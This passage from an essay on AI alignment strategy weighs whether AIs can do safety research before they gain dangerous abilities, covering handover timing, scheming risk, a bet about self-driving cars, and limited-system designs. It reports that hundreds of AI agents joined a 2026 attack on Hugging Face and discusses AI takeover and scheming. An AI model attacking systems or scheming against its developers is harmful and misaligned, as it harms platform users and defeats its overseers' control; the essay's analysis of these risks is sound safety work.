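Greenblatt and Stastny think developers can partly control the order in which AIs reach these thresholds. They want AIs to become capable of all safety work earlier, relative to when they acquire more dangerous abilities. Companies already have good commercial reasons to make AIs better at programming. They have fewer reasons to improve AIs' judgement on questions where nobody can check the answer, such as how to manage the risks of AI itself, so extra effort there could make a difference. An AI might also become far better than humans at something narrow and useful, such as proofs in one branch of mathematics, without becoming much more dangerous.

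They would hand over to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed, since more capable AIs are more likely to scheme. Even those AIs might think more than 30 times faster than people. At 30 times human speed, they would do seven and a half years of thinking in three months, so even a fairly short gap between the two thresholds could allow a lot of work. People would still have to check the early results at human speed.

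Redwood Research also gives a reason why the gap might not exist. Some safety questions come with very little data, so an AI may have to match the best human experts at learning from a few examples. Because AIs can train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime, one that learned this efficiently could soon far surpass people at almost everything. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that safety work does not need this ability, but they aren't confident. They also consider it unlikely, though possible, that AIs will take over before being able to do all the safety work.

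This is perhaps a better argument for a fixed order than the comparison with red and blue cars, because it is about a particular ability that both thresholds might require. Researchers could also test it by measuring how efficiently AIs learn from small amounts of data and checking whether their judgement on hard questions improves even when that efficiency does not.

### A bet about a drive across America

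Elverlin offered a bet on a similar question in the discussion under his critique of OpenAI's plan. He bet that there would be no period longer than three months in which AI could contribute as much to alignment research as *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the risks of advanced AI, but couldn't drive from New York to San Francisco with no human help except for things like filling the tank.

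He admitted that he had no strong argument for this, only an intuition about chimpanzees. He could imagine an exceptional, well-trained chimpanzee having a 0.1% chance of completing the drive, but not any chimpanzee producing something comparable to *Superintelligence*.

The driving half of the bet has arguably happened. In the last days of 2025, a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported that his car had driven itself about 2,700 miles from Los Angeles to South Carolina without him taking over. The route was different and he sat behind the wheel throughout, but Elverlin's terms exclude intervention but not supervision. At the start of 2026, driverless taxis were also carrying passengers in several American cities. No company was selling a driverless trip across the country, but that matters less for the bet because, as Yudkowsky observed in 2021, cars may be able to drive themselves well before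 anyone is allowed to sell them for that purpose.

The other half of the bet is hard to score. *Superintelligence* was influential largely because it organised a set of arguments and persuaded people to take them seriously, and that influence took years to become clear. Automated researchers have produced better training methods, but nobody has a way to compare their value with the book's. Elverlin would lose only if an AI had matched the book more than three months before one could make the drive, and there is no obvious candidate from before late 2025. The bet is going his way, but he hasn't clearly won it.

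It also depends on whether a "level of AI capability" means what the whole field can do or what one system can do. Moss's drive counts only in the first sense, because a Tesla can't do alignment research.

Winning the bet would not support Elverlin's wider argument much in any case. He explained AGI-completeness as the idea that a large class of tasks are equally difficult, which implies that the two abilities should arrive at about the same time. But he wins if driving comes first, even by decades. In a fair test of equal difficulty, he would lose if *either* task came much before the other. Driving is also not the sort of ability that makes an AI a threat to its developers, so the order of these two tasks is very weak evidence about the danger claim.

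### General models and limited ones

Computer intrusion is a more relevant comparison. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI systems therefore had at least one harmful ability before anybody had solved alignment.

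For general models, this settles which ability comes first for harm of that size, but not for taking over the world. Developers train these models to be good at as many things as possible, and programming is among the most profitable. Someone who understands code well enough to fix it already knows much of what they need to break it. So it is not surprising that a model trained this way resembles System B in some respects before it has all the abilities of System A.

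A deliberately limited system would be trained differently from general models, so their record can't establish whether it would become able to solve alignment before it became dangerous. Drexler's AI services and designs that avoid modelling minds are two proposals for such systems, but nobody has yet built one that does alignment research as well as language models do. There is therefore no direct evidence of how far training can keep dangerous ability below research ability.

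The gap probably depends on which abilities developers try to separate. An AI needs to write code to run alignment experiments, so making it a good experimenter and a poor hacker may be very difficult. Keeping it from working alone for weeks, or from learning how to manipulate people, looks more feasible. In the invented example, limiting either hacking or independent work would be enough, because that route to serious harm needs both. Developers would still have to measure the limit, since an AI trained on short projects may also be able to manage long ones.
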